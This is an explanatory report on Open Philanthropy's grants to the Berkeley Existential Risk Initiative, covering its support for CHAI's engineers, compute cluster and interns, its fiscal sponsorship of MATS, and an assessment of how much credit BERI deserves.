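# Open Philanthropy's grants to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), 2017 onward

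## What BERI is and what it proposed to Open Philanthropy in 2017

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is a small US public charity that gives free practical help to university researchers working on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. BERI hires people, buys equipment and pays bills for them. Andrew Critch founded it in 2017 and Sawyer Bernath has run it since 2020, according to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*.

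Critch, BERI's founder, has a doctorate in mathematics from UC Berkeley. According to his online biography, he was a research fellow from 2015 to 2017 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit concerned with the safety of advanced AI. He took leave from MIRI to help launch both BERI and its first client, UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), and by March 2018 he had accepted a post as CHAI's first research scientist, according to MIRI's *March 2018 Newsletter* (2018).

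CHAI, led by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, studies how to build AI systems whose aims fit human values. Russell co-wrote one of the most widely used AI textbooks. Most of CHAI's early money came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that for most of its history worked mainly as outsourced staff for Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). In 2016 it recommended $5,555,550 over five years to set CHAI up. Russell expected CHAI to spend between $1.5 million and $2 million in its first year if fully funded, according to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016). CHAI therefore already had substantial funding when BERI appeared a few months later and offered to help.

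### Why a group with money may be unable to spend it quickly

At the University of California, a researcher can have a grant to spend but no authority to sign a contract that binds the university. *Chapter 16* (2022), the current version of the university's purchasing policy, says a department can receive delegated authority for purchases of up to $2,500 per transaction. Anyone who buys without authority is liable for the bill.

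Hiring an outside contractor takes more steps. The *LHS Guide for Professional Services*, a checklist for UC Berkeley's Lawrence Hall of Science, dates from April 2017, about when BERI was getting started. It covered orders above $10,000, or above $3,500 if federal money was involved. The requester had to justify the price and explain why other suppliers were unsuitable. If university employees already did that type of work, union contracts could restrict the hire. Hiring an individual required an extra tax worksheet, and the contractor had to supply proof of insurance and a conflict-of-interest form. For contracts of about $100,000 a year or more, the university generally had to seek public bids from at least three vendors. University policy prohibited the contractor from starting before all this was finished.

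None of that gives a figure in days, and the nearest one comes from Cyclotron Road, a programme at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Setting up a consultant there took at least three weeks, and the consultant could not start work until the purchase order came through. The laboratory is separate from the campus, so this is only a rough guide. A three-week wait is a nuisance for a year-long job, but it makes it impossible to hire a contractor for a workshop two weeks away.

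As an outside charity, BERI can sign contracts in its own name and pay with its own money, so the university's purchasing rules don't apply. CHAI's $5.5 million was held inside the university, where BERI could not spend it, so a donor who wanted CHAI to have this kind of help had to pay for it separately. The university's slow purchasing steps are there to protect fair prices, union jobs and insurance cover. When BERI skips them, its donors are relying on BERI's own judgement instead.

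*Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty?*, posted by BERI's director as sawyer (2022), gives examples of what this makes possible: paying for monthly software subscriptions or contractors abroad, buying from a supplier the university does not support, or taking on a research assistant for a month at two days' notice.

### Two early requests

BERI had done very little when it applied for the grant, but it described two jobs in its 2017 proposal, both for CHAI.

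UC Berkeley's staff were not available to help set up CHAI's first conference because it was held on short notice and outside business hours. Under BERI's procedure, the executive director, then Critch, consulted BERI's advisers and vetted every task for its impact and "replaceability". BERI then hired an event coordinator, Roxanne Heston, who could be on site at those hours. Gianna Kone, Russell's administrator, wrote in a testimonial that this had been extremely helpful, and that an ongoing collaborator who knew Berkeley's contacts and policies could fill similar gaps.

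The web developer's case is closer to the purchasing problem. While CHAI was trying to hire a contractor through the university to maintain its website, BERI lent CHAI a developer already under contract to BERI. Researchers emailed him changes, and he usually made them the same day. Smitha Milli, an incoming doctoral student who had built and managed the site, wrote that she could now focus more on AI safety.

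BERI's *counterfactual effect* in that case is the difference between what happened with its support and what would have happened without it. Without BERI, CHAI would still have had a website, but Milli would have kept spending time on it until the university's own hire came through. BERI therefore saved a promising student some hours of work during the university's delay. That is worth something and was probably cheap to provide, but it is a good deal less than "BERI ran CHAI's website" might suggest. Critch was asking about the same effect in advance when he asked whether a task was replaceable, though this left BERI to judge its own usefulness.

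BERI has continued to do this kind of work as it has grown. In *BERI is Hiring*, Elizabeth, a later deputy director, wrote that she spent 35% of her time on direct support of university groups, such as hiring rounds, reimbursements and purchasing, and estimated that about half of BERI's work was unplanned. Donors who fund BERI's staff are therefore paying partly for them to be available when requests arrive.

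### Collaboration and fiscal sponsorship

BERI calls its ongoing arrangement with a group like CHAI a *collaboration*. The group remains part of its university, with its own staff and grants, and BERI supplies extra help from outside.

IDA, a documentary film organisation that sponsors projects, defines *fiscal sponsorship* in its *General Information FAQ* as a contract between a tax-exempt non-profit and a project that lacks that status but shares its charitable aims. The sponsor receives the donations because the project cannot. In the fullest version, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiscal Sponsorship*, the project is legally part of the sponsor, which owns its assets, is liable for its debts and employs its staff. CHAI did not need a fiscal sponsor, since UC Berkeley could already receive grants for it.

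The two arrangements also differ in who pays for overheads. Sponsors typically charge 5–15% of a project's revenue (Northeastern University School of Law, 2025). BERI charges its collaborators nothing, so it has to ask donors for *core funding*, which covers its own staff and running costs, as well as for the money it spends on each group.

### The request for $403,890

The proposal covered a year and a half. BERI asked for $403,890: $162,490 for core operations and $241,400 to hire contractors for CHAI. It also described an optional "stretch" of $245,810 for further contract work, some of it perhaps for other researchers.

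BERI proposed three roles for core operations. A part-time deputy director would support Critch, the unpaid director. Critch was also a full-time AI safety researcher and wanted to spend at most one day a week managing BERI. A part-time operations manager would replace the existing one and handle payroll, legal compliance and donations. A contract writer would work on the website, internal policies and grant proposals. Critch's limited time was an obvious bottleneck, because BERI was offering speed but every task went through him. BERI seems to have recognized this, since it listed the deputy director first among its core roles and said that person might later replace Critch.

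For CHAI, BERI listed six contract roles, roughly in order of priority:

1. a machine learning engineer, to reproduce published AI results in a form CHAI could use, turn theoretical algorithms into working code and release CHAI's software publicly;
2. a generalist for special projects, which could be as humble as finding ergonomic desks;
3. an event coordinator in the Bay Area;
4. a typesetter for papers written in LaTeX, the document system most computer scientists use;
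5. a Python developer, to review code and sort out conflicts between software packages;
6. an illustrator for papers and talks.

Unlike the two jobs BERI had already done, the engineering job at the top of the list was research work. BERI wanted engineers to work with CHAI on AI virtual assistant software, and it made a separate argument for them. It argued that academics need publications, so a young researcher gains little from building solid software, whereas a contractor who hopes to work in industry gains a lot. That argument could be right even at a university that buys things quickly. It could also be wrong even if the argument about bureaucracy is right, since finding a good event coordinator is no evidence that one can find a good machine learning engineer.

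BERI planned to reduce the hiring risk by trying people out. New contractors would usually get small projects for two months before BERI offered them anything larger, and the budget allowed for several trials per role. BERI counted this as an advantage over university groups, which find it harder to hire someone briefly and then let them go. But if BERI tried three engineers in turn and kept the third, the trials would take up six of the eighteen months.

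Core costs were 40% of the request. That is far above a fiscal sponsor's usual fee, but the comparison is unfair to BERI, which was still building an organisation and would recruit and manage people as well as handle money. Much of the core cost was also fixed, so its share would have dropped to 25% if Open Philanthropy had paid for the optional work too.

BERI reported having roughly $50,000 available: about $30,000 in the bank, nearly $15,000 in pledges, and a $5,000 loan due for repayment within the year. Core operations were budgeted at about $9,000 a month, so the money in the bank would have lasted a little over three months. BERI wanted eighteen months of funding up front because it could not otherwise promise contractors a year's work.

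BERI's earlier funding had been based largely on trust in Critch. In March 2017 he asked the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations for work on the long-run future, for $50,000. The fund gave $14,838, which was all it had, and other donors supplied the rest. In the fund's *March 2017* (2017), the manager's reasons included that the idea made sense, that he knew Critch and believed he could make it happen, and that he could check in "a year or two from now" to see how helpful it had been.

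### Open Philanthropy's reasons

Open Philanthropy recommended the full $403,890 in July 2017, without the optional extra. Daniel Dewey investigated the grant. Open Philanthropy's public reasoning, given in only a few sentences in *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, is that universities often find it hard to spend money flexibly on support services, and that BERI can supply those services to CHAI and could plausibly do the same for other academic institutions.

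Open Philanthropy described the claim about universities as an "impression" and gave no evidence for it. Berkeley's purchasing rules partly support it. The claim would have been wrong, or at least would not have justified spending $403,890, if CHAI could have hired the same people through the university with a few weeks' planning, which looks possible for some of the roles. The $241,400 for contractors comes to about $40,000 per role over eighteen months, well below the level at which Berkeley required public bids, and a machine learning engineer is seldom needed within days. The claim is much stronger for short, unpredictable jobs, where even a three-week wait is too long.

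Two small jobs could not show whether BERI was competent enough to fill the gap for CHAI. Evidence against it would have included requests that BERI had to turn down for lack of people, trial hires who did not work out, or contractors who took as much of researchers' time to supervise as they saved. Milli's remark that the web developer needed "almost no oversight" is encouraging on the last point, but research code probably needs more oversight than a website.

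Open Philanthropy was more cautious about the hope that BERI could help other institutions, calling it only plausible. The main reason for doubt was how much of BERI's usefulness came from being near CHAI. Critch had helped to launch the centre, and Kone had praised the prospect of a partner who knew Berkeley's contacts and policies, knowledge that would be of little use at Oxford. But Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had already expressed interest and had a few small projects under discussion. Later events mostly support the hope. Open Philanthropy went on to give BERI $150,000, which it said was intended to help establish new collaborations, and by July 2023 BERI counted over $6 million of support to groups at Berkeley, Oxford, Stanford, MIT and elsewhere. This wide uptake shows that BERI could work in other places, but not how much it achieved there, since people will use a free service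 even if it is worth only a little to them.

### Satisfied researchers as the measure of success

BERI admitted in the proposal that it did "not yet have a robust track record", though it pointed to its staff's records elsewhere. It declined to predict specific results, reasonably, because much of its work would be responding to whatever came up. It did expect its collaborators to "end up feeling satisfied and supported", which it considered a useful proxy for success to the extent that it trusted its choice of collaborators.

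Most of the argument depends on that condition. If BERI had lent the same web developer and typesetter to a laboratory whose research was worthless, the researchers would have been just as pleased, but the money would have bought nothing of value. Their satisfaction can show that the help was good, but not that the research mattered. Someone has to judge that beforehand.

For this grant, Open Philanthropy had its own judgement of CHAI to rely on as well as BERI's. It had examined CHAI and committed $5.5 million to it, though it was unsure how the centre would do. It gave a 50% chance that after two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with one or more of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. Having already made that grant, it could reasonably treat CHAI's satisfaction with BERI as a good sign. Satisfaction is a weaker sign when BERI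 adds groups that its funders have not examined, because they are then trusting BERI's choice of groups as well as its efficiency. Even with CHAI, Critch was not a neutral judge of whether the centre deserved help, because he had helped launch it.

Because CHAI paid nothing, its researchers also had no reason to weigh a contractor's help against what else the money could have bought. The proposal mentioned office snacks, travel booking and "essentially any amenity" a company might provide its staff. These would get high satisfaction scores whether or not they led to any research. BERI argued that feeling supported motivates researchers, which may be true, but satisfaction scores cannot show whether it is.

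BERI undertook to track four things:

- the requests it received;
- its reasons for agreeing to or refusing them;
- researchers' satisfaction, along with measures still to be worked out with them, such as hours saved or interruptions prevented;
- the hours its contractors worked.

Contractor hours measure what BERI spent, but are weak evidence of what it achieved. Hours saved would be far more informative because a funder could compare them with the cost, though they would depend on researchers' guesses. The record of refusals may have been the most valuable of the four, because turning down tasks the university could handle helps a charity focus on work that would not otherwise get done. BERI said it would share all this with funders in confidence and keep it off its website, so Open Philanthropy could check the results in a way that outsiders could not.

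The list did not include asking researchers what would have happened to their projects without BERI, but BERI asked them this in a January 2022 survey.

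## Grants for CHAI and the work they paid for

After 2017, Open Philanthropy made four more grants to BERI for CHAI. They totaled about $2.6 million as first announced, or $3.1 million if Open Philanthropy later doubled the grant for interns, as seems likely.

| Date | Sum | What the money was for | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | $250,000 | Machine learning research engineers for CHAI, hired "temporarily or permanently" | CHAI could make more progress with more engineering support |
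| November 2019 | $705,000 over two years | One year of machine learning researchers hired by BERI, two years of support for CHAI | To continue BERI's work with CHAI |
| Probably February 2022 | $1,126,160 | A compute cluster, other computing resources and a part-time system administrator | To continue BERI's work with CHAI |
| After February 2022 | $500,000 over two years, reportedly raised to $1,050,000 in May 2025 | Stipends, software and compute for CHAI's interns | To support research on potential risks from AI |

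The February 2022 date for the cluster grant is an inference. Open Philanthropy described that grant as following its November 2019 support and the internship grant as following support from February 2022, so the cluster grant is the obvious candidate for the February 2022 support. The higher internship figure comes from Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships*, a third-party copy of the funder's description. Open Philanthropy's own announcement and the copy of its text on Good Ventures' site both give $500,000. The higher figure is probably right, because the wording is otherwise almost identical and the funder's pages may predate the change.

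Open Philanthropy gave little justification for these grants. For the January 2019 grant, it relied on conversations with "various professors and students". If they were at CHAI, they were well placed to know whether CHAI needed engineers, but they also had a strong reason to want engineers at no cost to CHAI.

Open Philanthropy did not explain in any of the four announcements why the money should go to BERI rather than to the university. It came closest in a later grant for BERI's work with other groups, where it described BERI's services as "difficult or impossible to obtain through normal university channels", according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — University Collaboration Program*. How true that is depends a lot on whether BERI is getting CHAI an engineer, a room full of computers or an intern.

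### Engineers

In November 2019, the same month as the $705,000 grant, Open Philanthropy also gave UC Berkeley $200,000 for CHAI's graduate students and postdocs, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*. It seems to have funded students through the university, which has a standard way to pay them, and engineers through BERI, since they might stay only briefly.

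The most visible piece of engineering from this period is a software library called "imitation". CHAI (2019) released it in July 2019, six months after the engineering grant. Steven Wang, a research engineer, wrote it with Adam Gleave and Sam Toyer, who were doctoral students. Imitation learning means training an AI system to copy demonstrations of a task. The library included two well-known methods:

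- GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) trains a second network to tell the learner's behaviour from the expert's, and rewards the learner for fooling it.
- AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning) works similarly but also tries to recover the goal that the expert was pursuing.

Published algorithms like these are easy to get subtly wrong, and a researcher who compares a new method with a faulty copy of an old one will get a misleading result. A tested public version saves each group from writing its own. This is almost exactly the job that BERI had put at the top of its 2017 list. The library lasted, and a paper on it appeared in November 2022 with ten authors, including Wang (Russell 2023, *Progress Report*).

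Another engineer, Cody Wild, co-wrote "Adversarial Policies" with five others. "Adversarial Policies", which appeared in 2020 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, showed that an opponent could make AI players trained by trial and error fail while behaving seemingly at random. Russell (2020), in *CHAI 2020 Progress Report*, called this a serious failure mode in systems that had seemed robust under other tests. Several of Wild's co-authors, though not Wild, later helped to beat superhuman Go programs with a strategy that Russell described as too silly to fool a human.

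BERI's link to the two pieces of work is undocumented. CHAI's *Our People* lists Wang and Wild as research engineers from 2018 to 2021 without naming their employer. The same page identifies only one BERI employee, J.P. Gonzales, Stuart Russell's executive assistant, who handles administration, travel, events and press for Russell and CHAI. The omission for the engineers may mean nothing, since staff biographies often leave out the employer.

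The two 2019 grants probably paid for only part of the two engineers' time, even if BERI employed both throughout. Both engineers started before the January 2019 grant, though BERI's 2017 money could have covered their first months. The November 2019 grant included just one year of researchers' pay, which would have run out around the end of 2020 if BERI had begun spending it at once.

Even if BERI did pay them, CHAI would still have had Gleave and Toyer, who needed imitation learning code for their own research and could presumably have written some. It might have been rougher, and they might never have released it. If so, an engineer made the difference between private code and a library that strangers could use, which is valuable but much less than the whole library. For "Adversarial Policies", the engineer's contribution is even harder to judge, because a list of six names doesn't show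 how much the paper depended on Wild.

Wang and Wild also stayed about three years each. A hiring delay of a month or two matters little for a three-year job, and BERI's freedom to end a trial early made no difference to these two. BERI's speed may have mattered more for engineers who tried the work and left, but no such engineers appear among CHAI's alumni.

Wild came from data science in industry and went on to Google, which fits BERI's 2017 description of an engineer heading for industry, but Wang took a master's degree at ETH Zurich. CHAI lists a later research engineer with an industry background, Ian Baker, a start-up founder who had worked at Dropbox and wanted to bring industry's software practices to alignment research.

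The AI virtual assistant software that BERI wanted engineers to work on in 2017 seems to have come to little. In September 2020 Russell listed personal digital assistants among "possible targets" for showing that CHAI's approach could work in practice, alongside recommender systems and personal robots. This suggests that CHAI did not yet have a convincing assistant to show. The assistant was the only specific product BERI had named, though the engineers may have been better employed on the library.

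### The compute cluster

A compute cluster is a set of linked computers that researchers share, here to train and test AI systems. The $1,126,160 grant for the cluster was the largest of the four and made up more than a third of the total, even when the total includes the higher internship figure.

BERI's speed looks least useful for buying the computing cluster, because CHAI could plan that purchase months ahead. A university's requirement for competing bids might also save a significant amount of money on a purchase of this size. Employing a part-time system administrator suits BERI better. Somebody has to fix the machines when they fail just before a conference deadline, and it is awkward to create a university post for work that fills only a day or two a week.

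Open Philanthropy did not explain why CHAI should own machines rather than rent them from a cloud provider. Owning is usually cheaper if researchers keep the machines busy, but more expensive if they stand idle. Students may also be more willing to try risky experiments when they don't have to justify every rented hour. Both benefits depend on how heavily researchers used the cluster, so a record of hours used would be far better evidence of them than a list of papers.

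It isn't clear that BERI had the cluster running by the spring of 2023. Russell's progress report covers May 2022 to May 2023, a year in which CHAI's student researchers published 32 papers, and does not mention a cluster. CHAI's staff page lists Gonzales but no system administrator. Neither omission is strong evidence that the cluster wasn't running, because professors' progress reports are about research and seldom mention computers, and a staff page might leave out a part-time contractor. It could also have taken until 2023 to install machines ordered in 2022.

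Even if the cluster was in use, it would be a mistake to credit it with the 32 papers, because some of CHAI's work is theory that needs almost no computing, and students who did need machines may have had access to others. The relevant papers for judging this grant are those whose experiments were too large for the machines CHAI's researchers could use before.

### Interns

CHAI's internships suit BERI much better. The 2023 call, *CHAI internship applications are open due Nov 13*, invited undergraduates, master's and doctoral students, and working engineers from any country. Interns usually stayed 12 to 16 weeks, with flexible start dates, and received $5,000 a month in Berkeley or $3,500 remotely. Some lived abroad and belonged to other institutions, and a university that has to process each intern separately will spend a lot of effort on a stay of three or four months. BERI already pays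 contractors abroad, so it handles such arrangements routinely.

At those rates, an intern in Berkeley receives a stipend of about $14,000 to $18,000. If none of the money went to software or compute, the original $500,000 would pay for roughly 27 to 36 such interns over two years, and $1,050,000 would pay for about twice as many.

The programme was probably larger than the original sum allowed for. Rachum wrote in *Research update* (June 2025) that he was working in CHAI's office alongside 20 other interns. At the 2023 rates, stipends for 21 people would total between $290,000 and $390,000, more than the original grant provided for a whole year. That fits well with the reported increase in May 2025, though other donors may have paid for some of the interns.

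Ram Rachum's internship gives some idea of what the grants paid for. He had worked alone for three years, and he spent his first month in Berkeley studying why cooperation among his simulated agents rose and fell. He also presented his work at a weekly all-hands meeting. Many of the other interns had formed teams, but he preferred to make his own decisions. He might well have done similar research at home, so the internship mainly added colleagues and an audience. It could add much more for a student new to the field, if the mentors have time. An undated CHAI list names seven mentors, which would mean about three interns each for a group the size of Rachum's.

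According to *CHAI 2026 Internship Opportunities*, most internship projects lead to first-author workshop papers. The claim comes from a recruitment notice and should be treated with a little caution, but it is believable for a few months' work. Workshops usually review papers more lightly than the main conferences do and accept earlier-stage work, so the papers are better evidence that interns learned to finish a project than that they made important discoveries.

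Since the internship is largely a way of bringing people into the field, interns' later careers are a better test. Wang was an intern at CHAI before he became one of its engineers, which is encouraging. But he was an intern years before this grant, and Russell was already describing an internship programme in 2020, so the grant cannot have created the programme. The $500,000 may have enlarged it, kept it going or replaced money from somewhere else.

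Even a full list of interns who went on to work in AI safety would overstate the programme's effect, because CHAI picks applicants who are already able and interested. A fairer test would compare the interns with the applicants CHAI nearly accepted. If most of those applicants went into the field anyway, the stipends would have changed little.

### The larger grants to the university

BERI's grants supplemented much larger ones that Open Philanthropy made directly to UC Berkeley for CHAI. The 2016 grant launched the centre, and a small 2019 grant supported students and postdocs. A third grant provided $11,955,246 over five years from January 2021, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*. The three grants total $17.7 million. BERI's four grants add about $3.1 million, using the higher internship figure, so roughly one dollar in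 seven of the combined total went through BERI.

EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* puts Open Philanthropy's funding for CHAI at over $17.1 million as of June 2022. If a 2024 revision to the largest direct grant added about $600,000, the direct grants account for almost exactly that total, which would mean it leaves out the grants to BERI. Open Philanthropy had given BERI about $2.1 million for CHAI between 2017 and June 2022, assuming the likely date for the cluster grant is right. Dividing CHAI's output by the direct grants alone therefore makes the centre look a little cheaper than it was.

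The direct grants also deserve more of the credit for CHAI's best-known results. Russell named four former doctoral students as the alumni most likely to contribute to AI safety, and they had gone on to posts at Stanford, Princeton, MIT and DeepMind. The university's grants were meant to support students like these. BERI's engineers and office staff may have made some students more productive, as with the library, but there is no clear way to divide the credit for a joint paper between a student's stipend and an engineer's pay.

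BERI's contribution depends on what CHAI would have done if Open Philanthropy had given the same $3.1 million to UC Berkeley instead. CHAI would probably still have bought computers, hired an engineer or two and taken interns, but with more delay and paperwork. Most of what the money achieved would therefore have happened without BERI, unless the university's rules had blocked a hire or purchase altogether. BERI probably saved the most time and paperwork on the interns, because CHAI has to make the same awkward short appointments every year, and the least on the cluster, which cost the most.

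## Grants for MATS and other university groups

Paying people for a few months at a time suited BERI well at CHAI and became its largest job elsewhere. In March 2021 Open Philanthropy gave BERI $210,000 for stipends on a summer research fellowship run by the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI). In June 2022 it added $400,000 for the same programme, which matched promising students with mentors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to work on existential risk, had meanwhile given $333,000 for the wider partnership between BERI and SERI, according to Longterm Wiki's *General Support of BERI-SERI Collaboration*.

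Open Philanthropy had supported SERI in January 2021, apparently without going through BERI, so Stanford could presumably have taken the stipend money too. The case for using BERI is the same as for CHAI's interns. Open Philanthropy did not say in either announcement how many students it was funding, so the cost per student is unknown.

### The MATS grants

The partnership also produced a much larger programme, MATS, originally called the SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program. It pairs experienced researchers with people new to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. In November 2021, Open Philanthropy gave BERI $195,000 for a small first cohort, which it described as a two-month programme for students. Five months later it gave five times as much for the second cohort. From the third cohort onward, it split the money between BERI and AI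 Safety Support, a separate non-profit for people who want to work in the field.

| Date | Cohort | Through BERI | Through AI Safety Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | First | $195,000 | – |
| April 2022 | Second | $1,008,127 | – |
| November 2022 | Third | $2,047,268 | $1,538,000 |
| June 2023 | Fourth | $428,942 | $1,240,840 |
| November 2023 | Fifth, and perhaps later ones | $2,641,368 | $732,631 |
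| Total | | $6,320,705 | $3,511,471 |

BERI's share is about twice what it received for CHAI after 2017. MATS was also funded through a third organization, Conjecture, an AI company that provided office space and operations support in London, where it is based. In April 2023, Open Philanthropy gave Conjecture $245,000 to extend the third cohort there.

BERI received more than half of the money for the third cohort, only about a quarter for the fourth, and most of it again in November 2023. BERI may have had money left over in June 2023, but these changes also suggest that Open Philanthropy could move funds between recipients without disrupting the programme.

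### Fiscal sponsorship under another name

By 2023, MATS was no longer a collaboration in BERI's usual sense of the word, although Open Philanthropy had called the arrangement a collaboration with SERI. According to MATS's *Financial Transparency*, BERI was its fiscal sponsor until 2024. BERI's 2023 tax return, republished by the data site Siviq, supports this. It lists MATS as BERI's own largest programme, at $3,722,621 of $6,952,488 in total spending. MATS's co-directors, Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith, were full-time BERI employees, and both earned slightly more than BERI's executive director. BERI listed no grant to a separate MATS organisation that year.

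This looks like the fullest kind of fiscal sponsorship. Neither side seems to have published the agreement, and the first cohort may well have begun as an ordinary collaboration with a Stanford group, so it isn't clear when the collaboration became a sponsorship. By 2023, BERI was probably liable for a programme that cost more than the rest of its work combined.

BERI employed the MATS team, held the money and paid the bills. The team must have done nearly all the substantive work, such as finding mentors, choosing scholars and organising talks and workshops, because BERI's full-time core staff only grew from one person to two during 2023, according to *BERI's 2024 Goals and Predictions*. BERI's largest single expense that year was $1.6 million for travel, much of it presumably to bring scholars to Berkeley.

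AI Safety Support may have paid most of the scholars' stipends. BERI's grants to individuals in the US came to only $160,793 in 2023, which would be about $1,300 per person across two cohorts of around sixty. But this is a guess, because BERI could have recorded stipends under another heading, such as fees for services.

### Leaving BERI

MATS Research Inc. is now an independent US public charity and controls a UK company. Its separation from BERI took longer than the phrase "prior to 2024" suggests. BERI sent MATS Research $1,000 on 29 January 2024, apparently to test the transfer, and $499,000 four days later. MATS lists $1.5 million from BERI in 2024 and a final $450,000 in March 2025.

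BERI also kept spending on MATS directly. According to Siviq's copy of its 2024 tax return, BERI spent $3,219,325 on the programme that year, including $1,521,400 that went to MATS Research. BERI spent the other $1.7 million or so itself. MATS Research's own expenses for 2024 were $2.9 million, according to Impala's *MATS RESEARCH INC*, so BERI still accounted for more than a third of the two organisations' direct spending on MATS in MATS's first year of independence. Some of BERI's spending was probably for the winter cohort, which was already under way when the year began.

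Open Philanthropy moved its own grants to the new charity at the same time. Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research* records $3,382,029 paid directly to the charity, which matches two of the charity's 2024 receipts to the dollar. In May 2025, Open Philanthropy granted it another $23,648,000 over two years, according to Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research*. BERI had received $6.3 million for MATS over two years.

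AI Safety Support continued to receive grants for MATS after BERI stopped. It received $2,381,609 for the sixth and seventh cohorts in May 2024, according to Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support*, and $709,567 that October so that up to ten mentors and scholars could continue their research, according to another entry on Good Ventures' site. Neither sum appears among MATS's receipts, so these were almost certainly separate grants. If AI Safety Support handled stipends, it would make sense for MATS to take over its own payroll and leave stipends to AI Safety Support.

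### What became of the scholars

*Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, a call for applicants, has the most recent figures. MATS had supported 446 fellows by then. About 80% of its alumni were working directly in AI safety or security, and around 10% had co-founded AI safety start-ups, including Apollo Research. Fellows had co-authored more than 150 papers, with over 7,400 citations in total.

These numbers come from a recruiter, but an earlier survey supports the same conclusion. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) covers alumni of the first four cohorts, all from before MATS became independent. Of the 72 who answered, 78% said they were working on alignment, but those 72 were only 46% of the alumni. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others were working on alignment, to 90%, if all of them were. People who have left a field are less likely to answer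 questions about it, so the true share is probably somewhat below 78%, though it is unlikely to be anywhere near 36%.

In the same survey, about a quarter of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by at least a month, including 10% who said more than six months. Only 8% thought it had made their publication much better. These answers are more useful to a funder than job titles, but they depend on alumni guessing what they would have done without MATS.

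An analysis of MATS's 2025 alumni survey, which had 123 responses, is less useful than that number suggests because its figures conflict. Its table puts 83% to 100% of respondents in each cohort at AI safety organisations, but its summary gives a range of 50% to over 80%. For the newest cohort, the table puts 94% at AI safety organisations and 100% at leading AI companies, which is possible only if almost everyone was counted in both groups. The analysis also notes that successful alumni are the most likely to reply, and treats its results as an upper bound on MATS's impact.

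The respondents most often said they had been helped by better research skills (32 mentions), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). All of these come from the mentors, the teaching or the MATS name, and none depends much on which charity signed the contracts.

Selection is the bigger problem for any claim about MATS's effect. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort, around 600 reached the final stage, and MATS made about 120 offers. People that good at research might well have gone into AI safety without MATS. Comparing participants with applicants who narrowly missed out would help to judge CHAI's internships, but it would work much better for MATS, which turns down hundreds of strong candidates each year and could follow them up. No outside evaluator seems to have published such a comparison.

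### How much of the credit belongs to BERI

In 2024, BERI seems to have been useful to MATS but replaceable, since MATS kept growing after leaving it. The first four cohorts produced about 157 alumni, judging by the survey's response rate, and MATS had nearly tripled that number by early 2026. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* covers 36 scholars who stayed on for further research just after the separation. Within five months, 61% were working full-time on AI safety and another 22% were doing some related work. Those figures aren't directly comparable with the survey's 78%, but they don't suggest that results got much worse.

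Alumni careers are an imprecise measure of a payroll provider's work. If MATS's operations had got worse in 2024, the first signs would have been late payments and co-directors spending their evenings on insurance forms. Those problems would take years to affect where alumni worked, if they ever did.

The inference is also weaker for 2021, when BERI's help probably mattered most. To become a charity, MATS had to incorporate, write bylaws and apply to the tax authorities. It could not have done all this between a grant in November and a cohort that winter, so it would have needed to use another organisation's legal status. Stanford was one possibility, and AI Safety Support, which was handling money for MATS within a year, was another. MATS would therefore probably have found another host without BERI, perhaps a few months later. That delay could have prevented the first cohort, which was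 tiny but gave the team practice and gave Open Philanthropy some reason to risk $1 million on the second. On this view BERI brought MATS forward by perhaps one cohort, which matters a good deal in a programme that later grew so fast, but far less than making all 446 fellowships possible.

MATS became its own host rather than moving to a new one, and it kept its leadership, with Kidd still co-leading it. As a full sponsor, BERI would have owned MATS's assets and could have made the exit slow or expensive. Instead, it transferred almost $2 million to MATS. BERI deserves some credit for how easily MATS left, though this also makes BERI look dispensable.

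BERI was also cheap. It booked $742,769 to management in 2023, but $389,745 of that was grant money it returned to funders. The remaining $353,000 was about 5% of its total spending, at the bottom of the range that fiscal sponsors usually charge. BERI probably recorded some staff time under programmes instead, which would make the real figure higher. Starting a good programme one cohort earlier would justify a cost close to this.

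### Standards work and single laboratories

In February 2024 Open Philanthropy gave BERI $713,000 to develop AI risk management frameworks and analyse AI standards, following an earlier grant for this work in April 2022. Such frameworks set out how a company should identify and limit the dangers of a system it builds. Open Philanthropy made a separate grant for related work to the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, a research centre at UC Berkeley.

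Here BERI seems to have employed the expert itself. Its best-paid employee in both 2023 and 2024 was Anthony Barrett, a senior policy analyst, who probably did much of this work. His pay and benefits came to $231,045 in 2024, so the grant would cover about three years of one such analyst. Faster hiring is a weak reason for BERI to employ someone full-time for years, and the same applies to CHAI's longer-serving engineers. BERI may have offered a better salary or fewer restrictions than the university could, but Open Philanthropy did not say why it divided the money between BERI and the centre.

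At the other extreme, Open Philanthropy used BERI to pass small sums to particular researchers:

- $59,400 for Anca Dragan's InterACT Laboratory at UC Berkeley;
- $40,000 over three years for a project led by Samuel Bowman of New York University, to build a dataset and methods for research on aligning language models;
- $35,000 for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative;
- $30,000 over three years for Dylan Hadfield-Menell's Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT, which studies how people and AI systems interact.

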